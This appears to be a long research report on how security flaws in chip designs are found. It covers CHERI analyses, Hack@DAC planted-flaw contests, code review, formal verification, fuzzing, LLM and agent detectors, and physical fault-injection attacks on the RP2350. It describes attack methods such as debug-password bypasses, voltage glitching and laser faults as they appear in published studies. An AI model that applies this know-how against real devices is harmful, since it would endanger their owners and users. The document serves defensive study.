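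CHERI would block none of the 36 access control violations in the sample, such as a missing check on whether a user may perform an operation. In these cases the program does something it should not be allowed to do without exceeding its memory limits. Li and colleagues also compared CHERI with Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, on a subset of flaws in Linux device drivers. Rust would have prevented 84% of them, and CHERI 70%, or 38% if CHERI were used without revocation. Rewriting a kernel in Rust takes far more work than adapting one to CHERI. The main effort to make FreeBSD's kernel use capabilities throughout took about seven months. These percentages are expert judgements about old flaws, not results from attacks on a running machine.

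Li and colleagues found that some parts of CheriBSD's kernel still had more access than they needed. One routine returned a capability for all of physical memory. The kernel called it in 401 places, and developers had switched 107 of these to a version limited to a single page, a small fixed-size block of memory. Stagg's allocator flaw was dangerous in the same way, since it also involved a genuine capability that gave more access than it should.

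In *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux* (2026), Guzairov, Potanin and colleagues exploited capabilities that had ended up in the wrong place. When DARPA launched FETT, it said that CHERI could divide software into compartments and confine an attacker to the one they had broken into. Guzairov and colleagues assumed that one library inside a program was malicious, and tried to get from its compartment into the others. The library searched all the memory it could reach for more capabilities, then searched the memory that those capabilities gave it access to, and so on.

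Some capabilities were left in memory that another part of the program had released without erasing. Others came from the dynamic linker, the software that loads libraries. When asked to load one, it returned a reference to an internal record through which the malicious library could reach the rest of the program. In the demonstration, the library obtained a private key from the main program. Two of the four attacks failed on CheriBSD when its newer protections, one of them still experimental, were active. Guzairov and colleagues assumed the hardware was sound, so their results, like Stagg's, concern the software that hands out capabilities.

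CHERI's designers exclude physical attacks from its threat model. In *CHERI under Fault Injection*, Schreyer (2026) used a software emulator to examine what such attacks might achieve. Every valid capability has a tag, a single bit stored out of reach of ordinary software, and the processor rejects any capability without it. Schreyer simulated faults that flipped the tag, altered a capability's recorded limits or made the processor skip a check. One or two well-placed faults were enough for each of four kinds of attack, including buffer overflows and taking control of what the program runs next.

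In an emulator, every fault lands where the experimenter wants it. Someone disturbing a real chip with a voltage drop or an electromagnetic pulse would often miss, so Schreyer treats one or two faults as the minimum. CHERI still makes an attack harder, because none of the demonstrated attacks worked without a fault. But an owner with a large supply of chips could tolerate many failed attempts. Schreyer proposes adding error-correcting codes to the memory that holds capabilities, attaching cryptographic codes that reveal tampering, and making the processor repeat its most important checks.

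## Hack@DAC: competitions to find planted flaws in chip designs

The organisers of Hack@DAC plant flaws in chip designs and keep a list of them, whereas FETT's processors had an unknown number of flaws. The contest is named after the Design Automation Conference (DAC), a yearly meeting on chip-design methods and software that hosts the final.

### Why Intel and two universities started it

In 2011 Intel began tracing security flaws in its products to their causes. Kanuparthi and Khattri recall that few outside researchers were working on such flaws. Even specialist conferences concentrated on hardware Trojans, which are malicious circuits hidden in a chip, while Intel wanted more research on designers' honest mistakes. Newcomers also had little to practise on, because chip companies keep their RTL secret and published vulnerability reports did not include the faulty code.

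Finding flaws early also saves money. *The Hack@DAC Story* (Kanuparthi, 2024) uses a rule of thumb that a repair costs ten times as much at each successive stage. By that rule, a flaw that costs $1,000 to fix in the RTL costs $1 million once customers have the chip.

Intel therefore worked with the Technical University of Darmstadt (TU Darmstadt) in Germany and Texas A&M University to make flawed designs that anyone could study. They held the first contest in 2018. Kanuparthi told Schwartz (2024, *Intel Harnesses Hackathons to Tackle Hardware Vulnerabilities*) that Intel also wanted students to experience security research as chip companies practise it.

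### How the organisers make a target

The organisers first choose an open-source SoC that works reliably and runs in free simulators and on FPGAs. They then write a threat model and decide what the chip must withstand. In 2018 they set three goals: an ordinary program must not gain extra rights, software must not disable the chip, and the JTAG debug port must resist attack by someone with physical access to the device. Engineers use this port to inspect and control a chip from outside.

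The organisers of the first Hack@DAC kept the debug port in scope because a device's owner may be the attacker, according to their account, *HardFails* (Dessouky, Gens and colleagues, 2019). An inspector who distrusts a chip's owner has the same worry. But contestants receive only source code, so they cannot probe a chip or disturb its power supply.

The organisers then add protections that commercial chips have and the open-source design lacks. They have put a password on the debug port, restricted access to some input and output blocks, and added encryption units. They also change the start-up software so that an attacker's program begins without special privileges.

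The organisers then plant the flaws. For each type of weakness they pick from the CWE catalogue, they find a part of the chip that could plausibly have it and edit the code there. Many planted flaws imitate published ones. In 2018, others imitated mistakes that Intel's security staff had seen and corrected before manufacture, so outsiders would never have heard of them. The organisers also plant some flaws in several places to test whether a tool that finds one copy finds the rest.

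Teams then work on the design remotely for about two months. The best teams, ten according to Kanuparthi's slides, advance to a final at the conference. There they receive an updated design and commercial search tools that the software company Synopsys hosts in the cloud. The 2018 final lasted eight hours, and recent ones have lasted 48. Afterwards the organisers publish the design with the full list of planted flaws.

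In *Hunting Security Bugs in SoC Designs*, Bidmeshki, Zhang and colleagues (2020) describe competing in the 2018 contest. The organisers had kept the security requirements short and deliberately incomplete, so the team had to make reasonable assumptions about what the chip was supposed to prevent. This made the task harder than checking code against a complete set of requirements.

### What a report must contain

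Contestants get little credit for just pointing to a suspicious line of code. In 2018 they had to describe the flaw, locate it in the code, explain what kind of attacker could exploit it and what harm would follow, and propose a fix. Later editions also ask for a severity score, an account of how the team found the flaw, and a demonstration of the attack. The judges check whether the flaw is real, whether the team understands its effects, and whether the fix would work. In 2023 teams could earn bonus points for clever automation, according to SIGDA's *2023 Hardware Security Challenge Contest @ Design and Automation Conference (HACK@DAC)* (2023).

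The organisers demand so much because the original design is public, and a contestant could use a computer to list every difference between it and the altered version. Rostami, Singh and colleagues (2026) explain in *AttackonCTF* that the report was meant to make contestants show they understood what they had found. Language models have weakened this safeguard because they can turn such a list into an expert-looking report, and the organisers have responded with software that disguises the planted changes. Comparison helps less where the organisers have added a whole new unit, because there is no original unit to compare it with.

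Under these rules, a detection rate includes only flaws that a team found and explained well enough to satisfy the judges. A team short of time may not write up a flaw it has noticed but does not understand.

### From a simple microcontroller to a hardware anchor

The first target, PULPino, was a microcontroller with a single processor core. PULPissimo, used in the 2018 final, had the same kind of core but also supported specialised co-processors and could move data without involving the core. The later OpenPiton target had two cores running at different privilege levels. All three use the RISC-V instruction set, as the FETT processors did.

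Since 2021 the organisers have mainly used OpenTitan, an open-source design from a Google-backed project. OpenTitan is a hardware anchor, the kind of component on which attestation depends. It checks the software a machine starts with, stores keys and performs encryption.

In *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions*, Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) describe flaws they found in altered versions of OpenTitan in 2024 and 2025. One left debugging and factory-test functions on after the chip entered the state meant for customers. Another let software read the secret key the chip uses to authenticate messages. A third disabled the warning that should appear when the chip's source of random numbers fails a health check. Faults like the first two could help a chip's owner extract its secrets and fake its reports.

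Both the contest and the chip designs it targets have grown. The same team has run sister events at other conferences: Hack@SEC from 2020 to 2022, Hack@CHES in 2021 and 2025, and Hack@DATE in 2025. The whole series is now called HackTheSilicon. Kanuparthi counted more than 300 teams and 1,000 participants by April 2024, and in a 2026 paper Rostami and colleagues counted 15 competitions and over 1,600 participants.

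### What contestants found in 2018

The first edition attracted 54 teams, seven from industry and 47 from universities. Dessouky and colleagues conclude that these teams found 61% of the flaws, but that figure covers only PULPissimo, which contestants received just for the eight-hour final. The paper does not give the number of finalists. All 54 teams could spend two months on PULPino, but the paper does not report how many flaws they found in it.

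The 61% figure also combines planted and native flaws. The numbers below come from the paper's list of 31 flaws, where a flaw counts as found if any team reported it.

| Flaws in PULPissimo | Listed | Found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31 | 19 | 61% |
| Native | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Planted | 21 | 10 | 48% |
| Spanning several modules | 16 | 9 | 56% |
| Planted, spanning several modules | 11 | 4 | 36% |
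| Planted, within one module | 10 | 6 | 60% |

The high rate for native flaws is almost no evidence of the contestants' skill. The organisers say these flaws are on the list because participants discovered them, and nobody can list the native flaws that everyone overlooked. The planted flaws are a fairer measure, and contestants found slightly fewer than half of them.

A module is a block of code in an RTL design. Dessouky and colleagues argue that flaws spanning several modules are especially hard to find by reading, because a person has to follow signals from one file to the next. Nine of the 16 such flaws were found, but that figure understates the difficulty because five of the nine were native rather than planted. Among planted flaws the gap is wider, with 4 of 11 found when the flaw spanned several modules and 6 of 10 when it did not, though the numbers are so small that two or three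 more discoveries would have closed it.

The paper's text and its list also disagree. The text credits one team with finding flaws 4 and 15, both of which the list marks as missed. Flaw 4, a planted one, let software change a register that locks some of the chip's input and output pins. Flaw 15 was a native error in the chip's clock. Bidmeshki and colleagues add that they found several errors in PULPissimo's password check, and these may include flaws 9 and 10, which the list also marks as missed. If contestants found all three of the disputed planted flaws, the total rises from 10 to 13 out of 21, or 62%. (The text and the list also differ on which of flaws 2 and 22 was planted. Contestants found both, so the totals stay the same.)

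Even the lower figure combines every finalist's discoveries. The team credited with flaws 4 and 15 found them by running test programs on the simulated processor, a method that uncovered four flaws in all. The organisers have not published scores for individual teams. An inspector who hired one team instead of holding a contest should expect a rate below 48% under the same conditions.

### A password check that contestants broke

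The debug port's password was an obvious place to start, because the organisers had told contestants that the port needed protection. The PULPino chip received a 32-bit password one bit at a time and compared it with a stored one. Bidmeshki and colleagues noticed that the comparison covered only eight of the 32 bits, so an attacker needed at most 256 (2⁸) guesses instead of about 4.3 billion.

Repairing that line would have exposed a second mistake. The chip made its comparison when the last bit arrived but stored that bit only at the next clock tick, so it never checked the last bit properly. An attacker needed neither of these mistakes, because a third made it possible to skip the password altogether. Resetting the port left the "password accepted" signal at the wrong value. In a short simulation the team wrote to exploit this flaw, a command sent through the port right after a reset changed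 the chip's memory.

All three mistakes were in or near a few lines of code whose purpose was clear, and contestants could confirm them with a simple test. In the final, most teams easily found a similar flaw. PULPissimo has a setting called PULP_SECURE that turns on its privilege checks. The organisers had replaced it in places with a constant called PULP_SEC, and the name alone was enough to make a reader suspicious.

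### A key that nobody noticed was exposed

No team found flaw 20, which left an encryption key in unprotected memory. Commercial chips usually store the key in fuses. During start-up, the firmware copies it into special registers and then sets a filter so that only the encryption unit can read them. PULPissimo has no fuses, so the organisers kept the key in memory close to the processor.

The RTL shows the expected wire from that memory to the encryption unit, but not whether the key's address is in the protected range, because the firmware determines that when the chip starts. To recognise the flaw, a contestant had to consider the circuits and the firmware together and trace the key through a part of the design with 57 modules and almost 9,000 lines. Dessouky and colleagues report that the teams concentrated on the RTL alone. The formal-verification tools that the organisers tried afterwards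 also missed the flaw.

Size was not the only obstacle, since flaw 7, also listed as missed, was in a single module of 227 lines. This module checks requests to read or write memory and rejects those with a forbidden address. The organisers changed it so that if an error occurred while an earlier request was still in progress, the module accepted the next request without checking it.

Dessouky and colleagues worked out how to exploit this with two ordinary programs. The first repeatedly requests an invalid address and catches the resulting error, so the operating system does not shut it down. The second makes a single request for protected memory, which goes through if it comes directly after one of the invalid requests. The attacker can then overwrite the operating system's record of what the second program may do and take control of the machine. The paper does not explain why contestants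 overlooked the flaw, but one likely reason is that the module handles single requests correctly and fails only when requests overlap.

In flaw 9, the counter that tracks the attacker's position in the password wrapped round to the start after the last bit, which allowed endless further attempts. The organisers believe the flaw was hard to find partly because they had planted at least four others in the same debug unit. A finished product would seldom have so many serious mistakes in one small block, so the detection rate for the unit might have been different with only one.

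### The 2025 and 2026 editions

For the 2025 contest, DAC scheduled the remote phase for 9 March to 30 April and the final to start on 22 June. Eight teams competed for first place, according to George Mason University's *Hack yeah* (2025). Doctoral students from George Mason and the University of Florida won after working for almost 48 hours without a break. A team from UC Davis came third with a partly automated AI system.

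Nine teams took part in that year's Hack@CHES, according to *Excellence Has Been Recognized* (2025), an announcement from CALAS, a research group in Hong Kong. CALAS and George Mason each report that their own team came second, so they may have tied.

The organisers' announcements for 2025 do not give a sum of prize money. DAC promised the winners recognition at its award ceremony, and Kanuparthi's slides mention travel grants for US-based finalists. City University of Hong Kong's *Silver Award at Hack the Silicon* lists the Chinese technology company Huawei as the grantor of the Hack@CHES prize but gives no amount. DAC advertised the contest again for 2026, but that year's results, number of teams and prizes do not appear to be public.

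Detection rates for human teams also seem to be missing for every edition since 2018. SIGDA lists the winners of the 2023 contest but not how many flaws they found. Paria and colleagues sort the flaws they found into seven groups, the largest being failures to erase sensitive data and ways of exposing it. They do not say what share of the planted flaws they found. Rostami and colleagues count 50 planted flaws across the three 2025 editions but publish detection rates only for AI tools. The organisers must have the data for human teams, since they judged every report.

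The 2018 result is therefore the only public measure of what contestants can find, and it is badly out of date. Finalists in 2018 had eight hours and relied mostly on reading code and running simulations. Finalists now have 48 hours, and according to Kanuparthi and Khattri, most of the research teams in 2025 brought AI models they had trained themselves. The current rate could be much higher, although OpenTitan is a more complex target.

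### Using the contest as evidence about a product

Rostami and colleagues say the series has two main purposes, to train hardware security researchers and to supply realistic designs for testing search tools. Neither involves judging whether a chip is safe to use. The planted flaws also serve as worked examples in the CWE catalogue, where a designer can see what a given weakness looks like in code.

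The contest serves its stated purposes well. Before it began, researchers had few realistic designs on which to try new search tools, and now several research groups can test their tools on the same flaws. But success on a benchmark is easy to misread. Schwartz reports that Cycuity, which sells such tools, says its product can identify 80% of the hardware weaknesses in the CWE catalogue. That figure refers to known types of weakness, so it does not mean the tool would find 80% of the flaws in a particular chip.

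The same caution applies to OpenTitan. Nobody manufactures the contest version, and the flaws planted in it were never in the original. Native flaws are direct evidence about the original design, but the organisers' accounts of the OpenTitan editions give no count of them. Even a flaw listed as native may not have been a flaw in the original design. The list for PULPissimo includes the lack of a password on the debug port, but according to Bidmeshki and colleagues, the original design never restricted debugging, and the organisers added that requirement for the contest.

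Planted flaws also reflect what the people planting them already know. For years, processors ran instructions early, based on a guess about what a program would do next. Researchers did not reveal until 2018, with the Spectre and Meltdown attacks, that this could leak secrets. Someone choosing flaws to plant a few years earlier would probably have left out this kind of leak. None of the 31 flaws on the 2018 list leaks secrets through timing, although Dessouky and colleagues found such a leak in Ariane, another open-source processor they studied.

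AI verification chips could also contain deliberate back doors. Hack@DAC's planted flaws mostly imitate honest mistakes, and the organisers want contestants to be able to find and learn from them. A state that secretly weakened a chip would try to make the change look harmless and would not publish the original design for comparison, so contestants would presumably find fewer such back doors than planted flaws.

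An inspector could still use this method on a verification chip. If the chip's maker handed over its real RTL, the inspector could add a few flaws and count how many the reviewers caught while searching for flaws already in the design. If they caught few, the review would be too weak to rely on. Even if they caught most, that would be evidence only about flaws like the planted ones, and the inspector would still have to establish that the factory had built the design the reviewers read.

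## How contestants look for flaws: code reading, simulation, formal proof and AI

According to Kanuparthi and Khattri, teams in the first few years of Hack@DAC read the code by hand and ran simulations. From 2021 teams also used formal verification, which proves mathematically that a design has a given property, and fuzzing, which feeds a design large numbers of automatically generated inputs. By 2025 most teams had been using AI for about two years, and they used it on every flaw they submitted. They began with public chatbots such as ChatGPT and later trained their own models.

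The older methods remain in use. Paria and colleagues, who competed in 2024 and 2025, combined all of them and used the results of one to guide the next. A failed simulation, for example, might suggest a property to prove. Sometimes several methods led to the same flaw. Formal verification, an automated check of the code and a language model all pointed to an error that could make the chip erase the secret it uses to authenticate messages. But each method misses some kinds of flaws, so a contest's detection rate depends partly on which methods the teams choose.

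### Reading the code

Reading RTL requires only the source code and some idea of what the chip should protect. A reader who suspects a flaw then has to confirm it. Every team in 2018 used this method, which Dessouky and colleagues think can catch the widest range of flaws.

Reading code by hand can catch some flaws that the standard tools do not look for. When a program asks the open-source Ariane processor for memory it is not allowed to use, the processor raises an error. Dessouky and colleagues noticed that the error took a different number of clock cycles depending on whether the address was forbidden or just not in use. An attacker who times the errors can learn how memory is laid out, which helps defeat defences that hide the layout. Commercial verification tools did not track how long an operation takes, so someone had to follow the signals through at least seven modules and count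 the cycles.

Code reading has a weakness in that it depends entirely on the reader's skill and on which parts of the design they read. Kanuparthi and Khattri recall that early teams concentrated on their own specialities, often the encryption units or the processor core. Teams whose members could cover different parts of the chip generally did better.

Software called a linter automates the most tedious part of the job. It checks the source code against a list of rules and prints a warning when, for example, two connected signals have different widths or a register has no starting value. It covers many modules quickly, and it helped Paria and colleagues find that the power manager could skip an integrity check on the start-up memory. But most warnings have nothing to do with security, so somebody who understands the chip has to sort them.

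### Simulation

To run a simulation, engineers supply the RTL and a test, which is a sequence of inputs and expected outputs. The simulator produces a log and a record of how each signal changed. A failed test is strong evidence because anyone can rerun it.

Simulation misses whatever the tests do not exercise. Designers write most tests to confirm that the chip does its job, whereas an attacker looks for inputs that nobody intended. Diagnosing some flaws deep in a processor may also require simulating trillions of clock cycles, according to Dessouky and colleagues.

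Paria and colleagues ran OpenTitan's existing tests on the contest version. The failures led them to an encryption unit that did not properly erase its keys on command, and to another unit that delayed reporting an internal error. They had to investigate each failure, because a badly configured test can also cause one.

This approach probably works better in a contest than on a new product. OpenTitan's engineers wrote the tests for the original design, which presumably passed most of them, so a new failure points to something the organisers changed. The same tests had already missed the flaws that remained in the original design. The share of planted flaws detected may therefore overstate the share of flaws that simulation would find in a chip its makers have already tested.

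### Formal verification

Formal verification covers every sequence of inputs that its mathematical model of the chip allows, whereas a simulator tries one sequence at a time. The engineer writes a property, such as "an ordinary program can never change the lock register". A model checker then either proves the property or produces a counterexample, a sequence of events that violates it. The engineer can also name a secret and a place it must not reach, and the tool looks for a path between them. Paria and colleagues used this method to show that parts of an encryption key could reach a register that software can read.

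To use a formal verification tool, an engineer first has to think of the right property and express it in a form the tool accepts. After the 2018 contest, Dessouky and colleagues tested a leading commercial tool on the 31 flaws listed for PULPissimo. They knew every flaw in advance, chose the most suitable technique for each and studied the surrounding code before writing a property. Even so, they could write properties for only 17 flaws, and the tool detected 15 of the 31 (48%). Engineers who don't know what they are looking for would presumably do worse.

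The tool detected 67% of the flaws that could disable the chip and 60% of those that gave a program extra rights, but only 17% of those that leaked secrets. The 17% rate is a poor result for attestation, which depends on a secret key.

Formal verification and the contestants often found different flaws. According to the paper's list, both found eight of the 31 flaws, only formal verification found seven, and only the contestants found eleven. (The paper's text, however, credits a contest team with two of those seven.) Both missed five, including a weak hash function in the encryption unit. Together, they found 26 flaws, or 84%.

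Large designs cause a problem called state explosion. A chip's state is the combined contents of all its storage cells, so each extra one-bit cell doubles the number of possible states. Dessouky and colleagues give a figure of about 1.5 × 10²⁰ states, equivalent to 67 one-bit cells, for the modules involved in a single flaw, in which two blocks had overlapping address ranges. When they loaded the whole SoC, the tool ran out of memory and crashed.

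Buying more memory helps little when each cell added to the design can double the work. Engineers instead analyse a few modules at a time and replace the others with simplified versions. Choosing which modules to leave out takes judgement, because leaving out the wrong one can hide a flaw. The proof also applies only to the simplified model, so engineers lose the main advantage of formal verification, a guarantee for the entire design.

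The tool also misses flaws that involve both hardware and firmware, because it examines only the RTL, which does not show what memory the firmware will protect. It therefore missed PULPissimo's exposed encryption key, as the contestants had. An engineer can tell the tool to assume correct firmware settings, but then the proof will succeed even if the real firmware gets them wrong. In FETT, a proof about Sanctum's circuits would have missed the attacks on its enclaves, because those attacks exploited the security monitor's code.

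Language models have made properties easier to write. *LASA* (Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gives a model summaries of a chip's code and documentation, has it write properties and checks these with a commercial tool. The system found five flaws in the 2024 contest design. It also discards properties that are true only because the situation they describe can never arise. For example, "every request eventually receives a reply" is true of any chip where nobody can make a request. The system's properties reached an average coverage of about 88% across several designs. Coverage measures how thoroughly the checks exercise the code, not the share of flaws they would catch.

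### Fuzzing

A fuzzer generates inputs, runs them on the simulated chip and records which parts of the design they reach. It then alters the most productive inputs to reach further parts. This produces a collection of tests, some of which may break a rule that engineers have written into the simulation. In *Trusting the trust anchor*, Chen, Kande and colleagues (2022) drew on an earlier contest to argue that traditional methods neither scale to large designs nor check them completely. They looked to fuzzing to find flaws that cross the boundary between hardware and software.

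People who use fuzzing don't have to imagine each attack, but they still need a way to recognise a wrong result. A fuzzer may trigger a leak that nobody notices because no rule forbids it. Fuzzers can also miss code that is hard to reach, so Paria and colleagues asked a language model to write rules and inputs for whatever the fuzzer had not yet covered. One flaw they found made a serial port trigger data transfers at the wrong times.

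Flaws triggered by rare conditions remain difficult to find. If a flaw appears only when a 32-bit register holds one particular value, it would take about 4.3 billion random inputs on average to trigger it. Accidental flaws seldom depend on such a narrow condition, but someone hiding a back door could choose one.

### Asking a language model

A language model receives code, usually with a description of the chip and a list of common weaknesses. It returns suspected flaws with explanations and can write tests to confirm them. Because a whole SoC is too large for a model to analyse reliably at once, Paria and colleagues gave GPT-4o selected modules. GPT-4o flagged a setting that disabled masking, a protection against attackers who measure a chip's power use to deduce its key. The team treated every report as a suspicion until a simulation or proof confirmed it.

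Background knowledge greatly helps weaker models. For *SecureRAG-RTL*, Hasan, Airehenbuwa and colleagues (2026) assembled 14 flaws in modules from the 2021 contest, some of which they had planted themselves. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each found seven unaided, and three small coding models found four each. The system detected all 14 when it looked up relevant CWE entries and supplied them with the code, although the average improvement across models was only about 30%. The task was easier than a contest because the models examined individual modules, not a whole chip.

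False alarms are a persistent problem. In *LLM-Assisted Detection and Repair of Hardware Security Vulnerabilities in Verilog Designs* (2026), a model mistook the intended behaviour of two harmless modules for security flaws. In two other cases it identified the real flaw but could not write a working repair or test, even after several attempts. *HWE-Bench* (2026) tested repair on 417 bugs from the histories of real hardware projects. The best AI agent fixed 70.7% overall, but the rate fell from over 90% on small processor cores to under 65% on complex SoCs. These agents started with known bugs, so their scores do not measure their ability to find bugs.

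### Finding the edit instead of the flaw

Rostami and colleagues used the 50 flaws planted in the three 2025 contests to measure how much having the public original of a contest design helps in finding its flaws. They built four detectors and ran them with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

The simplest detector gave the model only a list of differences between the altered code and the original. The other three gave it the altered code and a search system that retrieved similar passages from the public project, which could include the original version of the same passage. One of these three also retrieved the project's change history, and another retrieved CWE entries. The four detected between 75% and 83% of the planted flaws, and the simplest did best.

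Rostami and colleagues then disguised the planted changes. They had a language model rename signals, rearrange logic and add harmless edits, and used another program to check that each rewritten circuit still behaved the same way. They repeated the test with two of the detectors. In the table, accuracy is the share of reported flaws that were real.

| What the model received | Detection rate before | Detection rate after full rewriting | Accuracy before | Accuracy after full rewriting |
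|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences only | 83.3% | 54.3% | 67.2% | 15.5% |
| Altered code, similar public code and CWE entries | 77.1% | 48.9% | 69.2% | 15.3% |

The detectors made about one false report for every two correct ones before the rewriting, and more than five for every correct one after it. Even the lightest rewriting, at a tenth of the full level, cut accuracy by about half.

Rostami and colleagues conclude that the models were comparing texts rather than reasoning about security. Their evidence only partly supports this. A detector that sees only differences is bound to raise more false alarms when someone adds harmless ones. Both detectors also found about half the flaws. All four detectors had some access to the original design, so the experiment does not show how the models would perform on a chip with no public counterpart. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones have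 superseded them.

The shortcut threatens planted-flaw contests whichever explanation is right. A team that finds 80% of the flaws may be good at analysing chips or only at spotting edits, and its score does not show which. An inspector with a new verification chip would have no clean copy to compare it with. An inspector who planted flaws to test reviewers would therefore have to withhold every earlier version of the design from them.

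Inspectors could legitimately compare a manufacturer's revised chip with the version they had already approved and concentrate on the changes. But a dishonest manufacturer could hide one harmful edit among thousands of harmless ones, much as Rostami and colleagues did.

### Searching real designs with AI agents

*MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for flaws nobody planted. It searches the source code of hardware anchors from three open-source projects: OpenTitan; Caliptra, which chip makers build into data-centre chips; and OpenPRoT, which supplies firmware for chips that check a server's other components.

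This kind of code contains many deliberate choices that look like mistakes. For example, OpenTitan's start-up code represents true and false as the hexadecimal numbers 739 and 1D4 instead of 1 and 0. These numbers differ in eight bits, so an attacker who disturbs the chip and flips one bit cannot turn false into true. An AI model without this background may report the precaution as pointless or miss places where it is absent.

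Mjolnir therefore begins with an AI agent that studies the project and summarises what it must protect and which oddities are intentional. Other agents then examine one file each and can search the rest of the code. After the system merges duplicate reports, a reviewing agent tries to reject each one. Another agent writes a test to demonstrate each remaining flaw, using the project's own simulators. The test must not change the product's code, because a real attacker could not do so. The reviewing agent then inspects the result.

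MacDonald and colleagues first tested Mjolnir on 34 known flaws in Caliptra's firmware. The developers had fixed these flaws after the training cutoffs of the two Gemini models used, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. Mjolnir found 10 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17 with the stronger Gemini 4 Argon, while the best simple agent found 7 with Flash and 12 with Argon. With Flash, Mjolnir initially found 18, but its reviewing agent wrongly dismissed 8 of them. Seven of the 34 flaws were missing precautions, such as not erasing secrets from memory, and Mjolnir's final list included none of these with either model.

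The system also produced 64 findings that the projects' maintainers confirmed as previously unknown and relevant to security. Of these, 37 came from repeated scans of one part of Caliptra's firmware. The paper counts a flaw each time a scan finds it, so the number of distinct flaws is smaller. The other 27 came from single scans of five more targets and include five flaws in OpenTitan's RTL, each demonstrated in simulation. The OpenTitan scan covered 100 files and 23,500 lines of code and cost $146.

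"Relevant to security" is a broad category here and includes missing precautions that matter only to an attacker who can also disturb the chip physically. When more than one maintainer judged the same Caliptra findings, they agreed only about half the time. MacDonald and colleagues settled the disputes themselves, mostly in Mjolnir's favour. They are withholding details until the projects have fixed the flaws, so outsiders cannot yet judge how serious the five in OpenTitan are.

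Even so, the OpenTitan result is striking, because Hack@DAC and its sister events have mainly used that design since 2021. The result does not directly compare people with AI, because contestants searched altered versions for planted flaws, and some of the five flaws may have entered the code after the contests. But years of contests on a design do not guarantee that a cheap search will find no flaws in it.

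### What a time limit now measures

People read slowly, so the eight hours of the 2018 final limited how much of the chip the finalists could examine. AI agents can examine many files at once, so a team with a larger budget can search far more in the same time. At $146 a scan, $10,000 would pay for 68 scans of OpenTitan's RTL.

Repeated scans are worth paying for, because language models give different answers each time. In five scans of the same Caliptra firmware with the same model, Mjolnir reported 25 distinct issues. Sixteen appeared in only one scan, and three in all five. Two teams given the same 48 hours could therefore search very differently. To interpret a contest result, an outsider would need to know which models the teams used, how many scans they ran and what they spent. The 13,000 hours participants put into FETT gave a rough idea of the effort in 2020, but a similar figure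 today would mean little without these details.

Finalists still have limited time to confirm flaws. At the 15% accuracy that Rostami and colleagues measured on disguised code, they would spend much of their 48 hours ruling out false reports, a problem that bug bounties also face. Mjolnir's reviewing and testing agents do part of this work, but they also discard some real flaws.

Contest results also go out of date faster than they used to. Switching from one Gemini model to the other raised the number of known flaws found from 10 to 17 without any change to the code. A state that had a chip's source code could repeat its search whenever a better model appeared, long after a contest had closed. Designers can do the same before manufacture, when they can still fix the circuits. Three hardware-anchor projects already run Mjolnir on proposed changes to their code, and it scanned more than 800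 changes in four months.

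## Exercises and research in which attackers hold the chip or alter its layout

An attacker who holds a chip can disturb its power supply, measure it while it works or take it apart, and can extract secrets this way even if the chip's source code is faultless. FETT's participants could do none of this because they accessed emulated processors over the internet, and neither can Hack@DAC's contestants, who receive only code.

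### How physical attacks work

Fault injection, which disturbs a chip to cause an error, works because a processor needs a steady voltage and enough time between clock ticks for its signals to settle. If the voltage dips or a tick comes early, the processor may skip an instruction or store a wrong value. If the skipped instruction blocks unsigned software, the chip runs whatever the attacker has loaded.

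The cheapest fault-injection equipment briefly lowers the supply voltage through the chip's pins. An electromagnetic pulse from a small coil above the chip affects a smaller area, and a laser can hit a few circuits at a time. A laser attack first requires removing part of the package to expose the silicon, which can ruin the chip. Thomas Roth, a co-founder of the security training company Hextree, says in Raspberry Pi's *30,000 badges and still no hack?* that fault injection once required a professional laboratory but is now open to almost anyone with basic skills.

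Side-channel attackers measure physical signals from a working chip, such as small changes in its power use or faint light from its transistors, that depend slightly on the data being processed. An attacker who records these signals over hundreds of thousands of encryptions may be able to calculate the key from the differences. The attack usually leaves the chip intact, but it requires the chip to repeat the operation many times with the same key.

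Attackers can also put an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its slot, and record or alter everything that passes through. To read a secret stored inside a chip, they can strip away its upper layers and examine the memory cells with a beam of electrons or ions, which destroys the chip.

### The RP2350 challenge

Raspberry Pi launched its RP2350 challenge in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacker conference where 30,000 attendees received electronic badges containing the chip. An RP2350 costs about a dollar, so contestants could afford to destroy several.

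Raspberry Pi had designed the chip to resist physical attacks. Its secure boot feature runs only software signed with the owner's key. Glitch detectors halt the chip when they sense a disturbance, and a co-processor repeats important checks and adds random delays to make faults harder to time. The company also published the start-up code. The target was a 128-bit secret in the chip's permanent memory, which software can write once but never erase.

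The four winning attacks came only after Raspberry Pi had doubled the prize to $20,000 and extended its one-month deadline. The extra time probably mattered more than the money for at least one winner, Marius Muench, who told Raspberry Pi that the work had taken several months and included many dead ends. A reader who commented on the extension had been unable to buy a board in the United States until the week before, and did not want to make irreversible changes to a conference badge. If others were in the same position, few people may have attacked the chip during the first month.

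#### The attacks

Aedan Cullen attacked the chip as it read its security settings from permanent memory. According to *Security Highlight* (2025), an account of the challenge by the chip-testing company Keysight, Cullen used microscope images, datasheets and patents to work out that this memory has its own power supply. Before reading the settings, the chip reads a known value to check for a power fault. Cullen cut the memory's power just after this check. The memory circuit then kept returning the known value instead of the real settings, and that value happened to turn debugging on.

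The off-the-shelf memory block kept its last value during a power cut. This was not a flaw in itself, but it made the attack possible because of the particular number Raspberry Pi had chosen for its safety check. A reviewer who read only the chip's source code would have had little reason to suspect this. In the talk *Hacking the RP2350*, Cullen described the chip as vulnerable "in at least one way".

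Muench used a voltage dip to make the RP2350 skip one instruction during a restart. The chip has a special restart mode that runs code from a chosen address without checking its signature, and only approved software should be able to request it. Raspberry Pi had added fault protection to the code that receives restart requests. A later routine relied entirely on that code's checks, and a single fault in the routine selected the special mode.

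The glitch detectors should have stopped this attack. According to slides by Muench and colleagues, Raspberry Pi had calibrated them for the chip's normal clock speed of 150 megahertz, but the start-up program that Muench attacked runs on a slower clock.

Kévin Courdesses used a laser to avoid the detectors. The laser pulse made the chip check the signature of a genuine program and then run a different one. *Laser Fault Injection on a Budget*, which Courdesses wrote as courk (2025), describes a laser system built from scratch and provides the files to make one. Keysight puts the cost of such home-built systems below €1,000.

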